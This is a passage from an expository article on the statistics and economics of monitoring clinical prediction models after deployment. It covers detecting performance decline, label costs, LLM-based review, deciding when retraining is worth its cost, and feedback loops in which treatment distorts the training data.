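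It also ignores the fact that patients come in whole numbers. Among 69 cases, a model with 90% sensitivity misses about 7 on average, and a model with 80% sensitivity misses about 14. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the hospital must set the alarm threshold at 12 misses, which gives it a 75% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Raising that chance to 80% takes slightly more cases.

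A small decline may not matter to patients, so a hospital might want to tolerate one. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend formal tests with stated error rates and a clinically chosen margin for acceptable decline. This is sensible, but the margin increases the number of cases needed. If the hospital tolerates a fall to 85% and wants an alarm at 80%, the test needs about 342 cases to distinguish the two.

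By the time the test has the 69 cases it needs, the less sensitive model will have missed about seven more patients than the old one would have, whatever the size of the hospital. A small hospital takes longer to collect those cases, so the model and the wards will change again before the test is finished. If the vendor releases a new version every year, the 69 cases collected over 2.3 years come from three versions, and the result is not clear for any of them.

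### Finding the patients the model missed

The hospital cannot calculate sensitivity from the flagged patients alone, because every case the model misses is among the patients it did not flag. If the model flags a tenth of the 3,450 patients, 3,105 are not flagged. About 7 of them will deteriorate if sensitivity is still 90%, and about 14 if it has fallen to 80%.

The hospital's computers can find these patients when the outcome is a death or a transfer to intensive care, but if a clinician has to judge the outcome, someone has to go through the unflagged records. Reviewing 3,105 records at five minutes each takes about 260 hours.

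Reviewing only the flagged patients would delay detection of a decline. The share of them who deteriorate would fall from 18% to 16%, assuming the model continues to flag a tenth of all patients. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 flagged patients, or 22,000 scored ones. The larger hospital would wait 13 months instead of nine weeks, and the smaller one nearly 15 years. The share would also fall if deterioration became rarer, even if the model were still as good at identifying the patients who deteriorate.

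Small numbers of cases also make published monitoring results hard to interpret. Conteh and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. If each quarter had included 50 patients with the disease and 500 without, the standard error of each quarter's AUROC would have been about 0.04, and the whole range could be due to chance.

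### Looking often without too many false alarms

A hospital that doesn't want to wait for the end of a long test may prefer to look every month. But if each of twelve independent monthly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

With ten models, the hospital should expect six false alarms a year, and the analyst has to investigate every one.

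A hospital that checks less often can miss a real decline. One institution that had been monitoring nothing began by asking for a check at least once a year, its chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues. A hospital that scores 1,500 patients a year has about 30 cases to check. A yearly test on those cases, with the chance of a false alarm below 5%, would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only 39% of the time.

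The larger hospital has about 33 cases a month. If it raised an alarm whenever the model missed seven or more of them, it would do so in half of the months after the fall and in about 4% of months without a fall. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole year, it would have to raise the threshold to nine misses a month. It would then detect the fall in only one out of five months.

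Both rules waste evidence because they start again from zero each month. Six misses in March and six in April would trigger neither rule, although together they are suspicious. A *control chart* plots a measure over time against limits that separate ordinary variation from a likely change. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. Here it would keep a running total over the patients who deteriorate. Each miss adds ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69 and each flagged patient subtracts 0.12, the size of ln(0.80 / 0.90), but the total never falls below zero. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit. About six flagged patients cancel out one miss, so the total stays low while sensitivity is 90% and tends to climb once sensitivity has fallen to 80%.

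| Rule at 33 cases a month | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Seven misses in a month | 2 years | 2 months |
| Nine misses in a month | 20 years | 5 months |
| CUSUM, set to match the nine-miss rule | 20 years | A little over 3 months |

The CUSUM chart shortens the delay in detecting a decline but does not remove it. Raising the chart's limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, so the hospital has to decide how to balance the two.

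A *sequential test* is useful when the hospital needs to settle one question, such as whether version 2 has 90% or 80% sensitivity on its own patients. After each case, the hospital either gets an answer or collects more data, and the test's error rates account for this repeated checking. For the drop considered here, the test needs roughly a third fewer cases on average than the fixed sample of 69. It can take well over 69 in an unlucky run, though, so the hospital can't be sure when it will have an answer.

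A small hospital can use a much simpler rule, such as investigating whenever the model misses two deteriorating patients in a row. At 90% sensitivity, this happens once every 110 cases on average, and at 80%, once every 30. With 30 cases a year, the hospital would have a false alarm about every 3.7 years and detect a fall to 80% after about a year. Two misses in a row are weak evidence, enough to justify spending a day checking the input data and release notes but not enough to conclude that the model is unfit for use. With so few cases, a short investigation based on weak evidence is probably better than waiting years for strong evidence.

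For running many checks at once, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits a hospital with ten models better than trying to avoid every false alarm, but someone still has to work out which alarms are real.

### Making each label count

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had plans for surveillance after deployment. They propose that the hospital first test whether the data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen and looks for the patients most affected. The hospital can therefore use fewer labels when the data haven't changed.

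How much it saves depends on the type of change, because comparing inputs alone can't reveal concept drift. The proposed test for concept drift compares inputs and outcomes together, so the hospital needs labels even when nothing appears to have happened.

In *active labelling*, clinicians concentrate on the most informative records. Dolin and colleagues point to two-sample tests that select which patients to label while controlling the chance of a false alarm. A common method is to train several models and label the cases on which they disagree or are unsure. In the earlier example, the clinicians might review every unflagged patient with a score just below 0.10 but only a random tenth of those with lower scores, and count each miss in the lower-scoring group ten times.

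The random tenth is important because, after the change in infection treatment, the model makes confident errors about patients whose data look typical. Clinicians who reviewed only uncertain cases could miss all of these errors.

Another way to use fewer labels is to replace the true outcome with one that arrives sooner or costs less to collect, such as a billing code, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These substitutes are noisy, and Dolin and colleagues warn that they can become less reliable over time, so the hospital also has to monitor the substitute using at least some real labels.

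Dolin and colleagues also object to rival *conformal* methods, which track how unusual new cases are according to the model. These methods assume that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but hospital cases from the same site or season tend to resemble one another. The objection is fair, but it applies in part to their own tests, which assume that cases within each period are independent draws from one distribution, a limitation they acknowledge. An influenza outbreak halfway through a test, for example, could make its stated error rates wrong.

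These methods reduce the number of records that clinicians must read, but the smaller hospital still has only 30 deteriorating patients a year unless it pools its cases with other hospitals. The shortage is worse for subgroups. If a tenth of the deteriorating patients are over 85, the hospital has only three such patients a year and would need 23 years to collect 69.

Fixed limits on subgroup differences produce many false alarms in small samples. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alarm that goes off when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for both men and women, and a hospital checks 25 cases from each group. The measured gap will exceed ten percentage points about a quarter of the time.

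### Five models as a second opinion

A hospital can also look for doubtful results without waiting for labels. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for software that looks for bleeding in the brain on scans. The monitor works without access to the vendor's model, which suits hospitals that have only the finished product.

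The monitor consists of five smaller models with different designs, all trained to find the same bleeds. Each reads the scan separately, and the monitor counts how many agree with the vendor's software. High agreement suggests that the radiologist can be more confident in the result, while low agreement suggests that the scan may need a closer look or a second opinion.

The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that warnings were worthwhile at every prevalence examined when the vendor's software flagged a bleed. When the software flagged no bleed, warnings gave modest gains if bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

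For example, suppose the vendor's software finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed on 10% of scans without one. The monitor issues warnings about half of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. The table shows the number of warnings about scans on which the software found no bleed.

| Scans with a bleed, per 1,000 | Missed bleeds questioned | Correct results questioned |
|---|---|---|
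| 20 | 1 | 44 |
| 300 | 15 | 32 |

With 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans, a radiologist has to recheck 45 scans to find one missed bleed. With 300 bleeds per 1,000, about one warning in three leads to a missed bleed. But when bleeds are rare, most positive results are wrong. At 20 per 1,000, the software reports 18 real bleeds and 98 false ones, so almost every warning about a positive result is correct.

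The monitor also requires training its five models on labelled scans for each use. Fang and colleagues recognise that institutions with little labelling or computing capacity may be unable to do this. A smaller training set might be enough, because performance began to level off after roughly a quarter of the full set. Four or five models worked best. Performance also differed by gender, age and race.

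The results in the brief concern confidence in individual scans. A hospital could also track the monthly share of scans with low agreement among the six models as a sign of decline. But if a new scanner causes all six models to make the same error, they will still agree, and this measure will miss the problem. The hospital therefore still needs to check a random sample of scans, including those with full agreement, against radiologists' final readings.

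### How UW Health found its fault

Conventional checks revealed the fall in diagnosis-code accuracy at UW Health from 79% to 35%. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the first months of the note-writing software in 2024, when 20 clinicians used it across 8,527 visits. Employees of Abridge, the software's vendor, co-wrote the paper.

Before the change, the hospital's note template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit, which reminded the clinician to support each one in the text. The team left the list out to simplify the template and make use of the AI's own assessment. Some notes then omitted diagnoses on the billing list, some included diagnoses that weren't on it, and others described a diagnosis more or less specifically than the list did. The fault came from how the hospital had fitted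 the language model into the records system, not from a decline in the model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed it.

A manual review of 797 visits with 17 clinicians revealed the problem. The team restored the list and retrained the clinicians, and accuracy returned to 80%.

UW Health also had an automatic monitor, which compared clinicians with and without the software where it could. In the four-week window when the problem surfaced, the monitor showed use of the software down 6.8 percentage points, time on notes up 0.43 hours per eight-hour day and work outside clinic hours up 0.33 hours. All three confidence intervals included zero, so these measures gave no clear sign of a fault that had cut coding accuracy by more than half.

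Detecting a fall this large takes few labels. Putting 79% and 35% into the sample-size formula gives about six notes. The formula is unreliable for samples this small, and notes by the same clinician tend to have the same faults, but a few dozen notes from several clinicians would probably have been enough. A small clinic can review that many. The larger review was useful for measuring the fall precisely and finding its causes.

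Professional coders spent 598 hours reviewing diagnoses, which the team judged unsustainable for the larger trial that followed. The team therefore built an automatic reviewer from another language model, GPT-4o, and ran it on 30,468 visits, checking only the ten most common diagnoses. The reviewer's compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores. It was less reliable on individual codes. It was correct on 88% of the codes it assigned, but it found only 66% of the codes it should have found. It may be good enough to show that compliance has fallen in a given month, but it is unreliable for any single note, and its scores could be too high or too low on average despite the high correlation.

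### Monitoring systems that write

The deterioration model returns one number, and within 24 hours the hospital knows whether the patient deteriorated. A drafted discharge summary, however, has no single correct version. It can omit an allergy, invent a symptom or state a suspicion as fact, and a reviewer needs the patient's record to notice any of these errors. Dolin and colleagues exclude generative systems from their framework because they consider monitoring an unsolved problem even for predictive models. They add that generative systems bring further difficulties, such as varying outputs and invented content.

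Clinicians' edits could provide labels without extra annotation work, but they are ambiguous. In the Taiwanese handover system, nurses edited more than half of the drafts. If that share fell, the drafts might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped reading them carefully.

A hospital may also use one language model for dozens of tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring each task separately is impractical and can hide weaknesses the tasks share. It adds that the usual reason to expect decline, that patients become less like those in the training data, applies poorly to a model not trained for a particular clinical task or population. It proposes *capability-based monitoring*, which groups tasks by the ability they need, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts.

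In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model for discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each type of document, but too rarely to notice a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it discovers that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input solves the problem in all three tasks.

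Grouping the tasks helps detect faults in the model they share, but it can hide faults in one task's prompt, template or data, which is the kind UW Health had. Suppose the share of documents with an important omission rises from 2% to 5% in all three tasks. By the sample-size formula, detecting this takes 191 documents in total across the three tasks. If only the patient instructions get worse, and each task supplies the same number of documents, the combined rate rises from 2% to just 3%, and detection takes about 1,400 documents. Checking the instructions separately would again take 191.

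Alongside grouping, Kellogg and colleagues would keep individual monitoring for the riskiest uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human checks. For the rest, they suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and that people review the ones it flags. The screening model also needs regular checks against human judgement, and these must include outputs it did not flag. UW Health's coders would not have learned that the automatic reviewer missed a third of the codes if they had looked only at the ones it found.

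The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial, and Kellogg and colleagues expect the computing and staff to be expensive, perhaps more than some institutions can afford. For smaller organisations, they suggest a "lite" version that covers basic safety guardrails and summarisation, with simple sampling and manual review. A clinic that reviewed ten summaries a week would need about 19 weeks to collect the 191 documents.

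## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

A hospital that detects that its model has declined still has to decide whether retraining is worth the cost. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, call the loss from keeping an old model the *staleness cost*. For the deterioration model, this is the harm from missed patients and false alarms that a model fitted to current data would have avoided.

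The *retraining cost* is the full cost of putting a new model into service. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis focus mainly on computing. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add collecting and cleaning data, the experts who deploy the model, and the extra risk of a new model. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, also includes validation, governance and disruption to users. For a hospital, labelling, revalidation and any regulatory approval will usually cost far more than the computing.

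### A model that went stale in 18 months

Many laboratories identify bacteria with a mass spectrometer, which measures the proteins in a sample. In *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues (2025) used these measurements at the University Hospital Münster in Germany to predict whether the bacteria would resist a particular antibiotic. A reliable prediction would reach doctors a day before the standard test result. The researchers trained models on samples from 2023 and tested them, without retraining, on samples from each of the next three half-years.

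| Bacterium | Antibiotic | Fall in AUROC within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | Oxacillin | 0.10 |
| *Escherichia coli* | Ciprofloxacin | 0.19 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | Piperacillin-tazobactam | 0.25 |

When the team trained and tested models on a mixture of samples from 2023 and 2024, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.85 for these three combinations. A fall of 0.25 from that level would leave a model not much better than guessing. The cause is unclear, but Wiesmann and colleagues suspect changes in the bacteria. They think changes to the equipment mattered little, because the laboratory calibrates every run. For most combinations, the share of resistant samples hardly changed, so tracking that share would not have revealed the problem.

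They recommend retraining twice a year, but they did not test that schedule or estimate its cost, and the hospital was not using the models to treat patients. Retraining should be unusually easy because the standard test supplies a label for every sample a day later. A laboratory could not simply use a newer model from another site, because models trained in Münster and tested on older Swiss data, or the reverse, lost 0.065 to 0.225 in AUROC.

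It is hard to know how typical this decline is. *From surveillance to intelligence* (Rabbani, El-Tanani and colleagues, 2026) appraised 41 studies of machine learning for antibiotic resistance and found that only 15 had tested a model on data from another place or a later period.

### The cheapest interval

A simple model shows how the two costs determine when to retrain. The figures are invented. Suppose a hospital owns its model, and each retraining costs K and makes the model fully up to date. Staleness losses then grow steadily, so that after t months the hospital is losing ct a month. If it retrains every T months, its average monthly cost is

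K / T + cT / 2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2K / c).

If retraining costs a hospital $40,000 (K) and its monthly losses grow by $1,000 (c) each month between retrainings, the cheapest retraining interval is √(2K/c) = √80, or about nine months. A hospital with a tenth of the patients has a tenth of the losses, so its c is $100. Its K is still $40,000 because most of that cost arises once per model, so its cheapest interval is about 28 months.

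| | Larger hospital | Smaller hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a month | 1,250 | 125 |
| Cheapest interval | 9 months | 28 months |
| Average cost a month | $8,900 | $2,800 |
| Average cost per patient | $7.20 | $22.60 |
| Staleness cost per patient | $3.60 | $11.30 |

The smaller hospital's cost per patient is about 3.2 times higher, and half of that cost is the harm from a stale model. A small organisation that minimises its own costs will therefore run an older model, and its patients or customers will bear the extra harm. If the smaller hospital retrained every nine months, its patients would be no worse off than the larger hospital's, but its total cost would rise by 74%, to about $39 per patient.

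A hospital does not need precise figures to use the formula, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. By the same formula, retraining every six months, as Wiesmann and colleagues suggest, is cheapest when K is 18 times c. If each retraining costs $40,000, monthly losses would have to grow by about $2,200 each month for that schedule to be the cheapest.

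Delay adds a cost that more frequent retraining can't remove. If revalidation and approval take six months, the model is already six months old when it enters service. The cheapest retraining interval stays the same, but the larger hospital loses another $6,000 a month, which is more than it spends on retraining.

The calculation also depends on who bears the harm. A hospital may pay for extra days in intensive care, but the patient suffers most of the consequences of a missed deterioration. If the larger hospital counts only a quarter of the harm, its cheapest retraining interval doubles to 18 months, and so does the staleness cost per patient. A formula can correct for this only if someone puts a price on the harm or sets a limit on how much is acceptable.

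### Schedules and alarms

The assumption of steady losses fits the decline in Münster fairly well but fits the invented hospital badly, because a new lactate machine and a new infection treatment each changed the model's accuracy there within weeks. If a change of this kind costs the larger hospital $5,000 a month, retraining pays for itself in eight months, provided nothing makes the new model obsolete first. The smaller hospital loses $500 a month, so it would need 80 months, and it will probably have a different model by then.

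When losses come in jumps, retraining on a fixed schedule wastes money in quiet periods and responds late to changes. An alternative is to retrain after an alarm, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether this works better.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed retraining schedule with two kinds of alarm in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other was ADWIN, a common detector that compares errors in older and newer data. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, the schedule beat both alarms after sudden and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. The alarms did better only when the data alternated between two states.

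The alarms did worse because they triggered retraining at the wrong times or too rarely. The error threshold used most of its allowed retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change, while ADWIN missed gradual changes and left retrainings unused. Dasari also tried ADWIN on card transactions in which fraud was rare. In 51 of 54 configurations, it used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms before the change was supposed to happen.

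When the model also learned from every new case, none of the policies was meaningfully better than never retraining. But this was a simple linear model that received each correct answer immediately, which few hospital models do.

Katz obtained nearly the opposite result in a simulation. His best policy keeps a second copy of the model learning in the background and retrains the deployed model when the two differ by an unusual amount for the deployed model's age. Averaged over 72 scenarios with changing data, this policy's total cost was about a third lower than that of the best fixed schedule. It beat a CUSUM alarm in 58 of the scenarios, although the average saving was only 2.5%.

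The two experiments account for the cost of retraining differently. Dasari limits the number of retrainings but adds no penalty for each one, which favours a schedule that uses them all. Katz penalises every retraining, which counts against a schedule that keeps retraining when nothing has changed. A hospital that pays tens of thousands of dollars each time is closer to Katz's case. However, Katz tuned and tested the alarms on simulated histories with the same kinds of change. A small hospital has one short history to tune on, and its next change may not resemble the last.

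*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a rule that a hospital can apply by hand. It should retrain when

P(shift) > cost of retraining unnecessarily / cost of failing to retrain after a real shift.

If these costs are $40,000 and $100,000, the hospital should retrain once it thinks a lasting change is more than 40% likely. For a hospital with a tenth of the patients, the second cost is $10,000 and the ratio is 4. No probability can exceed 1, so this hospital should not retrain even if it is certain of a lasting change. A hospital can also use what it already knows to estimate the probability. For example, a small rise in errors is stronger grounds for retraining after the laboratory installs a new machine than in a month with no known changes.

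Katz's results suggest that the calculation should not be too elaborate. He also tested two policies that explicitly estimated the loss from waiting and compared it with the cost of retraining. The CUSUM alarm, a simple threshold tuned with the costs in mind, worked better. The two policies beat it in only 6 and 2 of the 72 scenarios.

### Recalibrate or retrain

Recalibration can be much cheaper than full retraining because it estimates two numbers instead of a whole model. Suppose it costs $4,000, including the checks, and removes all of the staleness. The smaller hospital's cheapest interval then falls from 28 months to nine, and its cost per patient falls to $7.20, the same as the larger hospital pays with full retraining. A small hospital could therefore save more by finding out whether recalibration is enough than by perfecting its timetable.

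Whether retraining is worth its cost depends on how the model has failed. Recalibration suits cases like the kidney-injury models in Guan and colleagues' review, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking, so it could not have recovered any of the AUROC that the Münster models lost.

AUROC can also fall for reasons that retraining cannot fix. If a hospital starts treating its healthiest patients at home, those who remain are more alike and harder to rank by risk, even for a perfect model. The hospital can test retraining more directly by recalibrating the old model and training a candidate on the same recent cases, then comparing the two on later cases that neither has used. It pays for labels and computing but can avoid the cost of approval and installation if the candidate is no better. A hospital with only 30 deteriorating patients a year may be unable to tell which model is better. Recalibration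 is then probably the safer choice, because it requires estimating fewer numbers from so little data.

*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* includes part of this test in its plan for maintaining a laboratory tool that screens for drug-resistant *Klebsiella*. The team would retrain the model every six months, and immediately whenever performance misses one of four targets. Each time, they would also refit the component that converts scores into probabilities. They would install the new model only if its AUROC on recent cases is at least as high as the current model's.

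This protects patients from a worse ranking, but a candidate that only matches the old model can still go into service, so the laboratory may pay for an update that improves nothing. A hospital that wants to save money should require an improvement large enough to cover the cost. The four targets also equal the performance the team measured, so an unchanged model could miss one by chance.

Published studies rarely give a hospital enough information to choose between the two remedies. Only 5 of the 41 studies that Rabbani and colleagues appraised reported calibration.

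### CARA: counting errors near the cases that matter

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis wrote an algorithm, CARA, that decides after each batch of data whether to retrain or keep the current model. It tries to minimize the combined cost of retraining and of using an outdated model. The user has to express the cost of retraining in prediction errors, for example by deciding that one retraining is as costly as 150 misclassified cases.

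CARA estimates staleness from recent labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new cases the model has to score. For a new case q, recent labelled data D and a model M, the estimate is

Ψ(q, D, M) = (1 / |D|) Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(M, x, y).

Here sim(q, x) measures how similar the new case q is to a labelled case x, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. CARA calculates staleness by adding up the estimates for all new cases and subtracting the total it gets when D is the model's original training data. If a model has become worse for children but the hospital now uses it only for adults, the estimated staleness stays low.

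One version of CARA retrains when this estimate exceeds a threshold, another when the accumulated estimate exceeds one, and a third at fixed intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have cost least on 25 past batches. The researchers tested CARA on synthetic data and three real datasets, and compared it with ADWIN and with DDM, another alarm based on the error rate. They also calculated, in hindsight, the best possible sequence of decisions.

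On the real datasets, the threshold version's total cost was 6% to 26% above that optimum, while the alarms' costs were 57% to 286% above it. The table shows accuracy and the number of retrainings, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Dataset | CARA with a threshold | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 68%, 2.4 retrainings | 72%, 20.0 | 73%, 11.6 |
| Flight delays | 60%, 27.7 retrainings | 62%, 24.0 | 60%, 10.6 |
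| Forest cover | 66%, 16.6 retrainings | 80%, 43.2 | 76%, 26.0 |

The paper's abstract claims that CARA is more accurate than the alarms and needs fewer retrainings. These averages do not support the accuracy claim, and on flight delays CARA retrained more often than either alarm. The cost comparison also favours CARA because it measures staleness with the estimate CARA tries to minimise, instead of counting the errors the model actually made.

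### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

CARA estimates how stale the current model is today. Regol and colleagues also try to forecast how well a new model would perform, and how quickly it would decline in turn. Their method chooses between retraining and keeping the model in each period, so as to minimise

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period).

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. An organisation that makes a ninth as many predictions as another has nine times the α, if both have the same cost per retraining and per wrong prediction.

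The forecasts rely on a few past models. The researchers test each one on the data from its own period and on all later data, so seven or eight models give about 30 error rates. A linear regression then predicts future error rates from the dates of training and use, the gap between them, and a summary of how the data have shifted. Because there are so few observations, the predictions are uncertain. The method therefore uses a pessimistic forecast of total cost, the 95th percentile, and chooses whichever option, retraining or not, has the lower value.

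Regol and colleagues tested their method on two synthetic datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, restaurant and game reviews, and photographs of wild animals. They compared it with three kinds of drift alarm and all three versions of CARA. Their method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's cost was slightly lower on flight delays. The advantage over the next best method ranged from 18% on the animal photographs to less than 0.1% on one set of reviews.

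The electricity results also show what a high retraining cost does to accuracy. The test covered about eight periods.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues' method | 2.5 retrainings, 75% accuracy | 0.1 retrainings, 68% accuracy |
| Best decisions with hindsight | 5.6 retrainings, 83% accuracy | No retraining, 66% accuracy |

If the two columns represent organisations of different sizes, the smaller one accepts a less accurate model even when it makes the best possible decisions. The simple interval formula gives the same result, but here the losses come from real data and need not grow steadily.

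Both methods are far from ready for regulated use. Neither team tested its method on medical, vehicle or payment data. In their experiments, a new model enters service without approval, and all errors count equally, so missing a dying patient would count the same as sending a nurse to a healthy one. Regol and colleagues' method needs few past models, but it does need enough labels to measure each model's error rate in each period. The flight dataset has more than half a million records, far more than a small hospital would have.

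Regol and colleagues note that extensive validation in high-stakes settings makes α large. On the electricity data at α = 0.9, their method cost 2.69, compared with 2.78 for CARA and 2.68 for the best decisions with hindsight. Neither CARA nor the hindsight policy retrained in that test, so their decisions cannot explain the gap between them. The new method's advantage over CARA is no larger than that gap. When retraining is expensive, this test gives little reason to prefer a sophisticated method to keeping the old model.

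## How an update can make a system worse

Keeping the old model also avoids the chance that the new version will be worse, a risk that the cost formulas mostly leave out. The new version can be worse even if nobody makes a coding mistake, because the records used for retraining may be misleading or a supplier may change a component that the hospital had tested and tuned.

### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

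Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate if nobody acted on the model's alerts. The model flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80. The hospital then records 60 deteriorations, 40 among flagged patients and 20 among patients the model missed. The measured sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%, although the model flagged 80% of the patients at risk. More effective treatment would lower the measured sensitivity further.

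Retraining on these records makes the measurement problem dangerous to patients. The new model gives lower scores to patients who resemble the 40 whom treatment saved, so nurses stop visiting some of these patients, who then deteriorate.

Recalibration can do the same. Suppose patients who score 0.18 have an 18% risk without a nurse's visit and a 9% risk with one. Recalibrating on the hospital's records lowers their score to 0.09, just under the alert threshold of 0.10, so the visits stop and the risk returns to 18%. When the invented hospital changed its infection treatment, recalibration was the right response because the wards treated everyone with a suspected infection, whatever the model's score. If staff had given the treatment because of the alerts, recalibration would have been dangerous, and the hospital could not have distinguished the two situations using outcome data alone.

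In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such a model a victim of its own success and contrast it with a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which acting on a prediction helps make it true. In their hypothetical example of such a prophecy, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model puts the chance for similar patients at 0%.

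A self-fulfilling prophecy can make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can stay accurate after deployment and still cause harm, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients may be a sign that it is helping them.

### What simulations of these loops found

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated self-fulfilling predictions on 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed the record to a death, as if doctors had withheld treatment. They then updated the model on the altered records and reset its threshold, aiming to flag 20% of survivors each time.

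On unaltered test cases, the share of survivors flagged rose with each update, while the AUROC stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients much as before, but the false deaths in the records had shifted the threshold. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

Refitting the model on the past year's records alone was one of the worst ways to update it, because a larger share of those records was false. In one comparison, a model left unchanged since 1997 did better than one retrained on the altered records. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis because the simulated doctors followed every wrong prediction. When they followed the model less often, false alarms generally rose more slowly.

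Using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when acting on a model's predictions prevents the predicted outcomes, in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). In one simulation, they regularly retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care, each time setting its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and assumed that acting on its correct warnings prevented 5% of the predicted deaths. After one retraining, the model's *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag, was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on unaffected records, and its AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the relative loss of specificity after one retraining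 ranged from 9% to 39%.

That is a large effect for so few prevented deaths. Part of it may come from another assumption Vaid and colleagues made, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm through neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, the model's warnings save four or five people, while neglect adds about four deaths among patients with low scores. Catching 90% of deaths then requires a lower threshold, which increases false alarms. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a few altered records can do damage than that successful treatment alone does this much damage.

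A model can also spoil the data for a different model. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the team then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the injuries the kidney model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

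In a third simulation, the two models ran together. When staff acted on 75% of correct predictions, 5,841 of 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid because treatment prompted by the other model had changed the patient's condition. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, and they think issuing them in batches every few hours could be harmful. The invented hospital has this weakness because it scores its patients every four hours.

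A model already in use can affect the data used to develop its replacement. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4 of SPARRA, a Scottish risk score. While the team was developing it, general practitioners could already see version 3 scores and may have acted on them, which could have distorted the data for version 4.

### Recording who acted on an alert

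The easiest safeguard is to record, for every alert, whether staff acted on it and what they did. This takes one extra field and a few seconds of a nurse's time. Without this record, Vaid and colleagues point out, data from every patient the model flagged may be unsuitable for later training.

The record allows other corrections, but none is complete. Adam and colleagues got their best results by dropping every flagged patient from the new training data. In the example of 100 patients, this would leave only the 20 deteriorations that the old model missed. A hospital with 30 deteriorating patients a year and a model with 90% sensitivity would have only three a year to train on.

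Vaid and colleagues tried removing only the patients whose treatment had changed and, separately, adding a variable that marked them. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance, and the retrained models tended to rely too heavily on the marker. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a similar method, in which the model takes its own prediction into account when estimating the outcome. The paper warns that good results from this method can make naive deployment look safer than it is.

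*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs current data from patients whose doctors do not see the model's scores. At a hospital that scores 20,000 patients a year, a 5% hold-out set would contain 1,000 patients, about 20 of whom would deteriorate. If the model would have flagged 16 of them and treatment would have prevented half of those deteriorations, withholding the scores would lead to eight preventable deteriorations a year. That is hard to defend if the hospital already knows the alerts work, and 20 cases are too few for retraining.

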